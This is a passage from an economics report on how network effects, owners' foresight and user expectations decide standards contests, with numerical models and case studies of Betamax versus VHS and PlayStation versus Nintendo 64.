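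*New Network Goods* (Leão and Santos, 2003) shows that uncertainty about demand can reverse the two-owner result. Buyers in the model have different tastes, and at first neither they nor the two firms know which product most people prefer. The firms learn this from first-period sales. If the majority prefers one product in the first period and the other in the second, the early favourite has the advantage, which is the opposite of what Katz and Shapiro found. The difference makes sense because B's owner in the 1986 model knows that the second period will be good for B and uses the expected profit to cut its first-period price. An owner who doesn't know this has no reason to cut its price further than its rival does.

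The network advantage itself may also be hard to foresee. CP/M was the early standard among microcomputer operating systems, but MS-DOS replaced it. In *Adoptions and Orphans in the Early Microcomputer Market*, Gandal, Greenstein and Salant (1995) find that MS-DOS succeeded largely because so much application software became available for it, which was far from certain at the time. In the numerical example, if A has won the early group, it holds the late group by a margin of only 2. New software worth more than 2 to each of B's users would make A an orphan, the paper's term for an abandoned system, however well A's owner had priced in the first period.

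Farrell and Klemperer doubt that firms can predict future profits well enough, and pass enough of them on in early prices, for a future advantage to count as heavily as the simple model implies. They expect this feed-through to be too weak in most real markets, and to favour established products and products with owners. That seems the right default, so an entrant whose only advantage lies in the future should not rely on the result in the fourth row of the table.

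### What buyers have to understand

Early buyers in the model understand how the owners will price in the second period, so they know that the late group will follow them. They therefore ignore network size and compare first-period prices. Farrell and Katz also consider buyers with "stubborn" expectations, who assume that others will choose a particular firm, perhaps because it is well financed or has succeeded before. B outbids A by only 0.5 in the two-owner contest, so A would win if early buyers were willing to pay 0.6 more for it just because they expected everyone else to buy it.

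Understanding later prices matters in another way when the same people buy in both periods. Farrell and Klemperer show this with a version that replaces the network advantage with a cost of switching sellers. Let that cost be 3. A buyer who starts with A will pay 8 in the second period, and one who starts with B will pay 9. Short-sighted buyers look only at the first price, so B wins as before. Buyers who can predict the second-period prices, as B's owner can, want B to be at least 1 cheaper at the start. A is willing to charge 2, so B would have to charge 1. That is below B's limit of 1.5, so A wins.

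Future pricing power can even put an owner at a disadvantage against an open technology. Choi and Thum study early buyers who can either buy an old technology at cost or wait for a new one that arrives in the second period. Suppose the old technology gives a user 10 per period, the new one gives 18 in the second period, sharing a network with the other group of buyers adds 5, and all production costs are zero. If many firms supply the new technology at cost, a buyer who waits gets 18 + 5 = 23, compared with 20 from using the old technology for both periods, so early buyers wait and everyone ends up on the new one.

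If the new technology has a single owner, it will charge 8, the whole difference in quality, to those who waited. Early buyers would then get only 15 by waiting, so they take the old technology at once. The owner sells only to the late group, and can charge them only 3 because they give up the old technology's network. If it could have promised in advance to charge slightly less than 3, both groups would have bought from it and it would have earned almost twice as much. Choi and Thum suggest that the owner license its technology to competitors so that buyers can trust the later price to be low. Owning a technology helps when the owner can subsidise early buyers, but this owner can't do so because its technology isn't available in the first period.

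People in a laboratory behave somewhat like the buyers in the model. In Chakravarty's *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003), two sellers, each owning one technology, set prices for two groups of four buyers, and the groups bought one after the other. In some sessions, more than three quarters of early buyers chose the more expensive technology because they expected later buyers to choose it too. When one technology had built a strong network in the first stage, over 80 percent of late buyers joined it, usually at a higher price. The exact numbers did not match the model's predictions.

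In a companion experiment with one owner, buyers behaved much as the theory predicts, but sellers did little to exploit their installed bases (Chakravarty 2003, *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller*). That matters because the later price pays for the early subsidy. When only B has an owner in the numerical example, that owner has to charge late buyers at least 6.5 to recover what it lost on the early ones, and the model assumes it will charge 9.

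## Two patient platforms with no end date

Both owners in Katz and Shapiro's model know that the second period is the last. Most contests between standards have no known end, and a phone maker that loses one round can come back in the next. Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel (2020), in *Dynamic competition with network externalities*, study such contests and find that the winner can be harder to predict when both sides are very patient.

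In the model, two platforms, A and B, compete for the same users in every round. A user's payoff is the platform's quality plus a network benefit that depends on how many others join, minus the price. Users choose again each round and can switch freely, so there is no installed base, and the past matters only through what people expect.

At many prices, a user's best choice is to join whichever platform, A or B, they expect everyone else to join. Halaburda and colleagues assume that users then go to the *focal platform*, the one they expect others to join, and that the platform that won the last round is focal in the next. Apple had this advantage in 2012, when it took more than 2 million advance orders for the iPhone 5 in one day, before any application used the phone's new features. BlackBerry's phones of the same period got glowing reviews, but developers doubted that the phones would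 attract users and wrote few applications for them.

### What a takeover costs

Let the network benefit be 5 when everyone joins, and let A have quality 10 and B quality 13. A is focal. Prices here are margins over cost, so a negative price means selling at a loss.

In a single round, B will not charge less than 0, so a user who joins B alone gets at most 13. A user who joins A along with everyone else gets 15 minus A's price. A can therefore charge 2 and keep the whole market, even though its product is worse. B would win a single round only if its quality lead were larger than 5.

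To take over, B has to attract people who expect to be alone there. If A charges 0, staying with A is worth 15 to each user and joining B alone is worth 13, so B must pay each user a little over 2 to switch. In the next round B is focal and can charge 8, because its users get 18 before the price and would get only 10 by leaving for an empty A.

Suppose A never sells below cost. B then pays 2 once and earns 8 in every later round, which is worth doing if 8*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is more than 2, where *δ* is the discount factor. This holds for any *δ* above 0.2, so B would invest even if its owner valued a dollar next round at only 25 cents today.

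### Fighting back before a known last round

A's owner can also sell at a loss to keep its position. Suppose everyone knows there are only two rounds. Being focal in the last round is worth 2 to A and 8 to B, so in the first round A will accept a loss of up to 2*δ* per user and B a loss of up to 8*δ*. B has to undercut A by 2 to overcome users' expectations, so it wins if 8*δ* is more than 2*δ* + 2, which happens when *δ* is above one third. If *δ* is 0.5, A would pay users up to 1, and B wins by paying them just over 3, which is less than the 4 that its last-round earnings of 8 are worth today.

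A longer contest requires less patience from the better platform:

| Number of rounds, known in advance | Discount factor above which B wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | B cannot win |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| Very many | 0.20 |

Extra rounds help B because it earns more than A from each round as the focal platform. They also discourage A's owner from defending the market. With three rounds and *δ* at 0.5, the owner can see that A would lose the market in the second round even if it kept it in the first, so the owner does not bid below cost. B then takes over for 2 instead of 3.

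With a known end date, an outsider who knows the products' qualities and the owners' patience can predict the winner before the first round. But the advantage goes to the better product. Planning doesn't help A, because both owners plan equally well.

### Fighting back when there is no last round

For the game with no end date, Halaburda and colleagues look for equilibria in which each owner's plan depends only on which platform is focal. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither owner would want to change, given the other's. If *δ* is below 0.2, A keeps its lead. If *δ* is between 0.2 and 0.8, there is only one equilibrium, in which B takes over in the first round and keeps the market.

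When *δ* is above 0.8, there are several equilibria. B still takes over in one of them, but in another A, the worse platform, keeps the market forever because its owner would respond to losing it by immediately paying users 8 to win it back. Earning 2 a round afterward repays that sum only if 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 8, so *δ* must be at least 0.8. When *δ* is 0.9, the later profits are worth 18, so the threat is credible.

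B's owner therefore expects to pay 2 for a position that A will attack in the next round. B could hold on by pricing just below cost, but A would repeat its offer in every later round, and B would never recover the 2. The offer costs A nothing when users turn it down. So B does not try, and A collects 2 a round without ever paying the 8. A keeps the market even though, with *δ* at 0.9, a secure hold on it would be worth 80 to B and is worth only 20 to A.

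The threat works only when the contest has no known last round. Close to a known end, A could not earn back the 8 in the time left, so B could safely take over. Knowing this, A's owner would have less to gain from fighting a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A's permanent hold therefore never appears in a contest with a known end, even a very long one.

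In a third equilibrium, whichever platform is focal stays focal. It has odd features, such as the worse platform earning more from being focal than the better one would, and Halaburda and colleagues consider it unstable. Even if we ignore it, the winner is still undetermined, because the other two equilibria have different winners. When both platforms are patient, a worse one can even take the market from a better one. If B were focal and both owners expected A to be the aggressive one, A would pay the 8 and win.

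A discount factor of 0.8 is not unusually high. If a round lasts a year, it corresponds to an interest rate of 25 percent, and most established firms are more patient than that. If a round is a five-year product generation, it corresponds to about 4.6 percent a year. A chance that the market will disappear has the same effect as impatience, so a firm facing 5 percent interest and a 16 percent yearly risk of disappearance would have a discount factor of 0.8 with yearly rounds. For an ordinary company in a stable market with yearly rounds, the case with several equilibria probably applies.

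How much patience makes the winner uncertain depends on the quality lead:

| B's quality lead (network benefit of 5) | Discount factors at which B's victory is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| More than 5 | Any |

A platform owner with a large enough lead can count on winning, but one with a small lead also has to know which side everyone expects to fight before it can predict the outcome.

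Ordinary switching costs do not have the same effect as the network benefit. If each user instead faces a personal cost of 5 to change platforms, B wins whenever *δ* is above 0.4, and the equilibrium in which A stays on top despite great patience disappears. Users who face only their own switching cost can choose where they will start the next round, whereas no single user can change which platform is focal when there are network effects.

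A more practical objection is that B would close down if it never sold anything. Halaburda and colleagues reply that B may earn money in other markets. They also construct a version of the model in which users' tastes differ. In that version, the worse platform can dominate for ever while the better one keeps a small, profitable share.

### Qualities that change every round

The quality of games consoles and phones changes over time. When Halaburda and colleagues let the quality gap vary randomly from round to round, their model again has a single equilibrium if the gap varies widely enough. Each platform sometimes wins, and the one with the higher average quality wins more often as the owners become more patient.

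Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −17 to 23, with an average of 3, and the network benefit is still 5. B is then the better platform in 57.5 percent of rounds. Their formulas give these results:

| Discount factor | Largest quality deficit at which a focal B keeps the market | Quality lead B needs to take over from A | Share of rounds B wins in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
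| 0 | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 68% |
| Close to 1 | 8 | 2 | 70% |

B's owner expects to be able to defend the market later, so it will spend more to win today, even in a round when its product is worse. A's owner expects to lose the position again, so it spends less. If both owners are very patient and A has the better product in fewer than a quarter of rounds, A can lose the market even in a round when it is focal and its product is better.

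B's advantage is predictable only as odds, and it is modest. B wins at most about 70 percent of rounds, so a forecaster naming the winner of a single round would still often be wrong. The uniqueness result also requires large swings in quality. If the quality gaps are equally likely, the result applies if their range is more than four times the network benefit. With smaller swings, the owners' expectations of each other may decide the contest, as they do when qualities are fixed.

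### A reputation for fighting

The argument from foresight works best when only one platform looks ahead. In the example with fixed qualities, a patient B facing a short-sighted A takes over whenever B's discount factor is above 0.2, with no upper limit. A patient A facing a short-sighted B always keeps its lead.

A general theorem in Fudenberg and Levine (1989), *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, supports this. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen all earlier play. The long-lived player has an action it would most like to commit to publicly, and the opponents think there is at least a small chance that it is the kind of player who always takes that action. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player then earns nearly as much as if it were committed.

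The standard illustration is a chain store that faces one possible entrant after another. Suppose the store earns 2 if an entrant stays out, 0 if it tolerates entry and −1 if it fights. An entrant gains 1 if the store tolerates it and loses 1 if the store fights, so it enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. Wolitzky (2024) gives the proof in *Lecture 9* of a game theory course at MIT. Whenever an entrant thinks the chance is below one half and the store fights anyway, later entrants raise their estimate of the probability that the store always fights. In this example, that estimate at least doubles each time. If it starts at 1 percent, it passes one half after at most six such fights, and entry stops.

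With a discount factor of 0.99, a store that always fights earns an average of at least 1.82 per round, close to the 2 it would get from a public commitment. At 0.9, the guaranteed average falls to about 0.59, because six early fights matter more to a less patient owner. Greater patience makes the prediction more precise here but less precise for A and B.

The theorem can fail when the opponent is patient too. In *Lecture 5* of a course at Northwestern University, Pei (2023) works through an example by Cripps and Thomas in which two equally patient players each get 1 if they coordinate on one pair of actions and 0 otherwise. One of them may be committed to the right action, but the other may still hold out for a long time, for fear that an uncommitted partner will punish an early switch. Until the other player switches, the would-be leader has to keep playing the right action and earning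 0. As both become more patient, the wait can lengthen so much that the leader's payoff stays close to zero.

Pei also reports a result by Chan that goes further. When the players are equally patient and there is a small chance of commitment, almost any payoff above the worst an opponent can impose is possible in equilibrium, except in two classes of games.

The chain store belongs to one of those classes. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, prove that reputation still works between equally patient players if the leader's best outcome leaves the opponent with the worst payoff the leader can force on it. The opponent then expects too little reward to hold out. A platform contest seems similar because the loser gets nothing, but their proof requires that only one player might be stubborn. If either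 might be, they expect a war of attrition. Two platform owners who can both threaten to win back the market seem closer to that case.

Being somewhat more patient than the opponent does not always help either. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) explains that an opponent who cares about the future needs to know how the leader would respond to moves nobody has made yet, which past behavior may not reveal. For example, a rival that has never attacked a platform has not seen how long the owner would keep fighting. The paper shows that some noise in what players observe can solve this problem, because accidents then occasionally trigger every reward and punishment, and the opponent learns the leader's whole strategy. The leader needs more patience when there is less noise.

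*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) adds a chance that the game ends for good, with the probability depending on the players' actions. Fear of this can remove even a very patient player's incentive to build a reputation. A platform owner with excellent foresight but little money might reasonably avoid the early fights that would have made its threat believable.

### What users expect of one another

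The focal-platform rule is an assumption about users, and different assumptions produce different winners. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish several ways in which people might guess what others will do. Applied to a single round with A at 10, B at 13 and a network benefit of 5, they give:

| Users expect everyone else to join | Winner | Winner's price |
|---|---|---|
| The platform that offers the best deal if all join | B | 3 |
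| The platform with the higher quality, whatever the prices | B | 8 |
| The winner of the last round, here A | A | 2 |
| A, whatever happens | A | 2 |

When users expect everyone to join the platform offering the best deal, or *surplus*, B can charge only for its extra quality, and users keep the network benefit. B can charge for the network benefit as well if users expect everyone to join the higher-quality platform regardless of price. Each user would then get 15 instead of 10 if they all moved to A at cost, but nobody expects the others to move.

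Expectations that follow past success and expectations that stubbornly favour A have the same effect in one round but very different effects over many. B can pay 2 once to become the focal platform if users follow past success, but must pay 2 every round if they stubbornly favour A, which is unprofitable however patient B is. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that a firm might have such loyalty because it has a convincing plan for future products or controls something that users need alongside the platform. Its rivals then gain little from small improvements and need a breakthrough, which in the example means a lead of more than 5.

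So an owner who can influence expectations may win with a smaller subsidy than one who can only cut prices. Farrell and Klemperer think economists disagree about these markets largely because they disagree about how well users coordinate. Optimists expect users to settle on the better offer, while pessimists expect them to follow past choices.

The assumption also explains why other models reach opposite conclusions about patience. Halaburda and colleagues point to Mitchell and Skrzypacz (2006), who assume that users' tastes differ enough that each set of prices can divide the market in only one way. In that model, network effects can protect the worse platform for a while, but the better one wins in the long run. Fudenberg and Tirole (2000) assume that users coordinate on the platform with the highest quality. In their model, the better product wins when owners are impatient, and patience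 protects the worse one.

*Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (Zhang, 2025) models platforms whose users determine quality by supplying the content. Some users care more about good content, and others care more about a large audience. The platforms compete through how much advertising they show, and the dominant one ends up with the whole market. A platform that commits to its advertising level first gains the advantage. In this model it is even harder for a newcomer to start with a small group of users, because an empty platform has no content to offer.

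### Whether the winner keeps the profit

In the two-period contest, competition passed much of the winner's gain to early buyers. With no end date, the winner can keep more of it. When *δ* is 0.5, B pays 2 to take over and then earns 8 a round, because A's owner expects to lose again and does not bid. When A holds the market by threat, B's owner has given up bidding, so A earns its 2 a round and spends nothing on defence.

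It need not survive if the firms must repeatedly compete for the lead. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) describes a contest in which, each round, a shock may force the firms to compete again for the leading position. The incumbent has an advantage whenever this happens, and keeps its position automatically in rounds without a shock. Even so, the firms together spend as much as the prize is worth. Chen (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition and Cross-Market Subsidization*, studies platforms that use money from one market to subsidise another and finds that the losses to society compound, because capital goes into subsidy wars instead of innovation. Chen considers this consistent with the history of Chinese platform markets.

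Whether a leader keeps fighting for users depends on its patience. Arthur and Ruszczynski studied this question, which Arthur had left open in 1989, in a many-period model with two firms and some randomness. In Farrell and Klemperer's summary, an impatient leader raises its price to profit now and tends to lose market share, while a patient one keeps its price low and strengthens its lead. In *Dynamic platform competition 'In' and 'For' the market*, Gautier and Poudou (2025) find an opposing effect when a platform competes with sellers that anyone can use without joining. As the platform gains members, those sellers cut prices more aggressively and the platform has less reason to fight for new users, so its prices may rise and fall over time.

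## Betamax and Nintendo: what a different strategy would have changed

The models so far use invented payoffs and discount factors. Economists have estimated these values from sales records for two real contests, between video recorder formats in the 1970s and 1980s and between games consoles in the 1990s, and then simulated each contest with a different strategy. Sony lost the first with Betamax and Nintendo lost the second, although both firms started from a strong position and had money to spend. If the argument from foresight is right, a better plan should have been enough for either firm to win.

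To re-run a market's history, economists first use monthly records of prices, sales and available titles to estimate how much sales rose when a machine became cheaper or its library grew. A firm that expects strong demand may charge more, which makes high prices seem to cause high sales, so economists look for price changes unrelated to demand, such as those that follow the cost of computer parts. They then add a rule for how firms set prices, change one fact about the past, and simulate what buyers and firms would have done in the following years. The accuracy of the result is limited by the accuracy of the estimated responses and the pricing rule.

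### The coalition behind VHS

Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) followed in 1976 with the incompatible VHS. Betamax took 58 percent of the market between 1975 and 1977 but fell behind in 1978, and by 1984 VHS was outselling it four to one. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992) argue in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* that VHS's early lead came from decisions about partners between 1974 and 1977, though they accept that chance could have produced it.

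Sony's leaders understood that no firm could establish a format alone. But they began preparing their factory before they approached other manufacturers in late 1974, which made the design expensive to change. The other manufacturers objected that Betamax could record for only an hour. In July 1975 Hitachi asked for a licence, and Sony refused. Sony was more interested in Matsushita, JVC's much larger parent company, and Hitachi would have needed Sony to build its first machines. In 1976 Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, said, "Sony is not an OEM manufacturer," meaning that it did not make products for other firms to sell under their own names. Morita later said it had been a mistake not to bring more companies together.

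Unlike Sony, JVC was willing to supply finished recorders to other firms and let them help refine the standard. It shipped recorders to Hitachi from December 1976 and to Sharp and Mitsubishi early in 1977, and it signed up most of the big European brands. The firms in the VHS group had sold nearly 60 percent of Japan's colour televisions in 1976, compared with 37 percent for the Betamax group, so they already had the shops and the customers. In the United States the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

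The American firm RCA wanted a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem, doubled the recording time to four hours within two months, and agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 machines by the end of 1977. By 1978 the VHS group had about 66 percent of Japan's capacity of 191,000 recorders a month.

The order of events supports Cusumano and colleagues. VHS had its coalition by mid-1977, before it led in sales, so the manufacturers were not simply following the buyers. It is less clear that any one firm planned the whole victory. The four-hour machine won over RCA, but JVC's staff had opposed it because it lowered the picture quality, and they stayed out of its development.

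### A more aggressive Sony

In *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, Ohashi (2003) estimates how much the size of each network mattered to American buyers. He finds that Betamax would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively early in the competition. This is the closest real counterpart to the owner in Arthur's market who buys the early lead, and it supports the view that a strategic agent can turn increasing returns into a predictable advantage.

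The result depends on what the VHS firms do in the simulation. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2007), a study of games consoles, places Ohashi's work among studies that either model only the buyers or treat the firms' side of the market as static. Neither kind includes a rival that looks ahead, notices that Sony is trying to take the market, and accepts losses to prevent it. The simulation is therefore closer to the case of one owner than of two.

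The data begin only in 1978, when most of the large manufacturers had already chosen a side, so they cannot show what would have happened if Sony had said yes to Hitachi. A price cut also wins customers only if the firm can build enough machines for them. Cusumano and colleagues report that demand in the first years grew faster than producers could supply it. In 1978 the VHS group could make about 126,000 recorders a month, and all other Japanese producers together could make about 65,000. For a big push, Sony would have needed more factories, or partners with factories, well before it began cutting prices.

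Network effects were strong enough to make an early push worthwhile. In *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, Sangin Park (2004), an economist at Seoul National University, studies the American market from 1981 to 1988. Park finds that VHS's network advantage explains at least 70.3 to 86.8 percent of the logarithm of its sales relative to Betamax, depending on the year. If VHS outsold Betamax four to one, a network advantage that explained 70.3 percent of the logarithm would by itself produce a ratio of about 2.7 to one, and everything else, such as price and quality, would multiply that by about 1.5. At 86.8 percent, the network advantage alone would produce a ratio of about 3.3 to one.

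In the early 1980s, this advantage came mainly from people expecting VHS to grow. So Sony would have had to change buyers' expectations as well as sell more machines. B faced the same difficulty when users stubbornly expected A to win.

*Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) reports a separate simulation by the same economist of how late Sony could have acted. It finds that Sony's moves during the contest interrupted the shift to VHS only temporarily, but it finds no critical mass beyond which the shift became irreversible. Sony could still have reversed it with a large enough strategic advantage. The size needed depended on the gap between the installed bases and on what consumers expected. This agrees with the arithmetic of Arthur's market, where an owner who is behind can still win but has to pay more.

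All three estimates rest on data that are hard to interpret. *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment* (Gowrisankaran, Park and Rysman, 2014) cites Ohashi's study and Park's first one as early examples of work that leaves important problems open. A video recorder lasts for years, so a buyer can wait for a lower price and more films, but such studies typically assume that buyers consider only the present. Sales of machines and titles also both rise as a new technology spreads, even if neither causes the other. Mistaking this shared trend for a network effect would exaggerate how much an early push would have compounded.

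### One million consoles or a tenth more games

The console contest has better data, and its main simulation lets both firms adjust their prices. Nintendo had led the previous two generations of consoles. Sony launched the PlayStation in the United States in September 1995 and had sold a million by the time the Nintendo 64 (N64) arrived a year later. Sony charged game publishers low royalties and licensed almost any game that worked. Nintendo charged more, restricted what publishers could release, and kept using cartridges, which cost more to make than Sony's CD-ROMs. By the end of the contest, the PlayStation had 1,158 games and the N64 had 277.

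*Dynamics of Pricing in the Video Game Console Market* (Liu, 2010) uses 66 months of prices, sales and game counts. The firms kept their costs secret, so Liu relies on analysts' estimates that a PlayStation cost $260 to make at its launch and $210 a year later, when an N64 cost $160 to make. Sony also collected about $72 in game royalties for each console it sold, and Nintendo about $56.

In Liu's model, a console's appeal to a buyer is

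taste − 0.0216 × price + 0.0026 × number of games,

plus seasonal and random terms. Dividing the last coefficient by the one on price shows that a hundred extra games are worth about as much as a $12 price cut. With equal libraries, the roughly 24 million keenest buyers would have paid about $34 more for an N64 than for a PlayStation, and mass-market buyers about $63 more. At equal prices, the PlayStation therefore needed a lead of about 280 games to draw level among the keenest buyers. It was nearly there by June 1997, when Dubé and colleagues count 285 games for the PlayStation and 17 for the N64.

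The number of games in turn depends on the number of consoles sold, and more games then sell more consoles. At one million consoles sold, Liu's estimates imply about 136 games for a PlayStation and 7 for an N64. At ten million, they imply about 614 and 162.

Each month, both simulated firms choose the price that maximises their profit over the rest of a five-year contest, given the other's plan. Their prices differ from the real ones by 11.6 percent on average. When Liu makes the firms care only about the current month, the average error rises to 15.8 percent. This is modest evidence that Sony and Nintendo were already planning ahead, and it makes the first row of the results more interesting:

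| Lead when the contest starts | Sony's consoles after five years | Nintendo's consoles | Sony's profit | Nintendo's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony ahead by one million, as happened | 18 million | 15 million | $489 million | $512 million |
| Nintendo ahead by one million | 14 million | 18 million | $387 million | $566 million |

In the first row, Nintendo finishes behind even with the best prices it can set, because it had already chosen a late launch and a strict policy toward publishers. Changing the starting position by two million consoles changes the final gap by seven million, so an early lead grows a great deal in this market.

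Nintendo earns more than Sony in both rows, so it may have made more profit despite losing the market. These figures cover only one generation of consoles, though, and Sony also led the next one.

Liu also finds that with 10 percent more games, Nintendo would have overtaken Sony despite starting a million consoles behind, and would have earned another $71 million. Ten percent of the final N64 library is about 28 games, so Nintendo could have paid publishers about $2.5 million for each extra game before using up the gain.

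Part of the gain comes from Liu's assumption that Nintendo's royalties would also rise by 10 percent, or $5.60 per console. On 15 million consoles, this comes to $84 million before discounting, which is more than the whole gain. The higher royalties also give Nintendo a reason to sell the console for less. If N64 owners had instead spread the same spending over more games, the extra games would have helped Nintendo less.

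The estimated effect of games on sales, 0.0026, has a standard error of 0.0015, so a hundred games could plausibly be worth almost nothing or about twice the $12 figure. Dubé and colleagues find a clear positive effect using a different method, so the effect is probably positive, but the exact 10 percent figure is much less certain.

In Liu's simulation, switching from cartridges to CD-ROMs leaves Nintendo worse off unless the switch increases its number of games by more than 40 percent. Cartridges discouraged publishers, but they also made the console cheaper to build, so choosing them was not clearly a mistake.

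In *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, Clements and Ohashi (2004) study American consoles from 1994 to 2002. They find that low introductory prices are effective at the start of a console's life, while adding games becomes more effective later.

### When buyers try to pick the winner

Liu's buyers consider only the games available now, while Dubé and colleagues let buyers anticipate later games, so a buyer wants the console that other people will choose. The firms also look ahead, with a monthly discount factor of 0.99. The simulated contest begins with no consoles sold on either side and lasts 25 months, with small random shifts in demand.

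In the study's February 2008 draft, network effects raise the leader's expected share of all consoles sold by at least 23 percentage points. *Tipping the Balance*, Chicago Booth's summary of the study, gives the same figure. The leader's share averages about 83 percent, compared with less than 60 percent when network effects are weaker.

The market tips in this way when buyers have a monthly discount factor of 0.9 but not when it is 0.8 or lower. Even at 0.9, buyers are not very patient, since they value a dollar's worth of enjoyment a year from now at only 28 cents today. At 0.8, they value it at 7 cents. Dubé and colleagues assumed these discount factors rather than estimating them, but ordinary buyers could easily be patient enough for the market to tip.

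To isolate the role of luck, they also simulate two identical consoles, both with Sony's costs and appeal. When buyers value games as much as the data suggest, the leader again takes about 83 percent. In one equilibrium, buyers initially expect Standard 1 to win, and it wins in about 55 percent of runs. In the other runs, Standard 2 has enough good months early on to get clearly ahead, and buyers change their expectations. A mirror-image equilibrium favours Standard 2, so knowing the products and their owners is not enough to identify the favourite, as with Halaburda and colleagues' patient platforms.

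This is a serious problem for the argument from foresight. Both owners in the simulation plan ahead and sell below cost at the start. Because both plan well, neither gains much of an advantage from it, and luck in the first months decides which console dominates. An outsider could predict that one console would dominate, but would do little better than a coin toss at predicting which.

The contest is more predictable when the consoles differ as the real ones did. Sony attracts more games for any given number of consoles sold, while Nintendo has lower production costs. With these differences, Sony wins 84 percent of the runs, but this result depends heavily on the strength of the network effect. If buyers value games at only three quarters of the estimated amount, Nintendo wins all 5,000 runs, so an error of that size could make a planner confident of the wrong winner.

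The real market tipped less than the simulated one. By the end of the period Liu studied, Sony had sold about 45 percent more consoles than Nintendo, or about 59 percent of the two firms' total. Dubé and colleagues caution that they did not set out to explain the real outcome, and they leave out falling production costs and lasting differences between buyers. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, Lee (2008) gives other reasons why a console market may not tip completely. Some households buy more than one console, publishers can release a game on several, and people want particular games, not just a large number of them. Lee also asks whether the random shifts in demand should last more than a month. If they did, early luck would probably matter more.

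### How the rivals could have answered

In Liu's simulations, Sony can respond to a stronger Nintendo by changing its prices, but not by signing more publishers, lowering its royalties or launching earlier. The real Sony could also have paid for games if it saw Nintendo doing so. Ten percent of Sony's final library is 116 games, worth about $14 to each buyer by Liu's estimates, while Nintendo's extra 28 games are worth about $3.

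Sony also had more to gain from being early. In Liu's table, having the million-console lead instead of facing one is worth $102 million to Sony and $54 million to Nintendo. If both firms had understood this and competed to launch first, Sony would have been willing to spend almost twice as much as Nintendo. As with the two owners in Katz and Shapiro's model, the bidding depends on how much the lead is worth to each side, so it would have favoured Sony, the firm that won in practice.

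Nintendo may have had good reasons to launch the N64 late. Liu suggests that it might have wanted to earn more from its previous console, which was not a concern for Sony. The simulation also assumes that an earlier launch would have changed nothing else about the N64.

Sony's rivals in the video recorder market showed that they could respond to its moves. Between 1977 and 1983, Sony was first with most new features, including wireless remote control and high-fidelity sound, and Matsushita or JVC usually matched them within a few months. Matsushita also had the factories and distribution to fight a price war. Ohashi's result is good evidence that Sony priced and sold too cautiously given what the VHS firms did, but weaker evidence that Sony would have won if those firms could have changed their strategies in response.

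### What the losers could have known

The simulated strategies also rely on information that came too late. Liu's estimates use sales from 1996 onward, but Nintendo had to choose its format, launch date and royalties before there were any sales. Liu found the 10 percent figure by trying different increases in a model already fitted to the finished contest, which Nintendo could not have done in 1994.

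Sony knew even less in 1974. Cusumano and colleagues describe the home video market then as wholly speculative. Demand for recorded films, which led rental shops to favour the more common format, set off a second wave of adoption only in the 1980s. Sony would have had to predict a network effect from a rental business that hardly existed to justify heavy losses on early Betamax sales.

Sony could have avoided some of its mistakes with what people knew at the time. RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers in early 1974 and concluded that a recorder needed at least two hours of recording time. Sony heard this objection from RCA and then from Matsushita. It had also received Hitachi's request a year before most of the industry chose a format, and could have accepted it without forecasting the rental market.

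Experience of earlier contests hurt Sony with Betamax and later hurt Nintendo, but it helped Sony with the PlayStation. Before Betamax, Sony had compromised with Matsushita and JVC on a professional recorder, the U-Matic. Its managers came to see the compromise as a mistake, so they were reluctant to bargain over the home format. Nintendo's strict licensing had worked well with its 8-bit console of the 1980s because one American household in three owned the console by 1991, which left publishers little choice. Sony's policy of getting as many games as possible for the PlayStation was partly a lesson from losing with Betamax. Sony could adopt this policy before selling the first console because it didn't need to know what a hundred games were worth to a buyer.

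When a small change reverses a simulated contest, the contest was close. If 28 more games could have given Nintendo the lead, so could a few months of production trouble at Sony, and a popular PlayStation game could have returned the lead to Sony. An owner who wants a predictable win in such a market has to aim for a margin well above the smallest one that works in the simulation, and that larger margin costs more than the $71 million comparison suggests.

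## Both sides subsidise: Blu-ray against HD DVD, and free AI subscriptions in India

Unlike the firms in Liu's console simulations, real rivals can both spend on factories, partners and advertising, and the loser doesn't get its money back. Economists model this as an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. They have used it to study lobbying, research races and election campaigns.

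### When the loser pays too

Suppose winning is worth 200 to A's owner and 100 to B's owner, and both know it. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, because at least one owner would always want to change its spending. If A's owner planned to spend 60, B's owner could spend 61 and win. A's owner would then prefer to spend 62, and so on up to 100, where B's owner would do better to spend nothing. But if B's owner spends nothing, A's owner could win by spending almost nothing, and B's owner would then want to compete again.

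*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) describes the only equilibrium for two bidders, in which both choose their budgets at random. A's owner picks any amount from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. B's owner spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks an amount the same way. A wins whenever B's owner spends nothing and wins half of the other contests, so its chance of winning is 75 percent.

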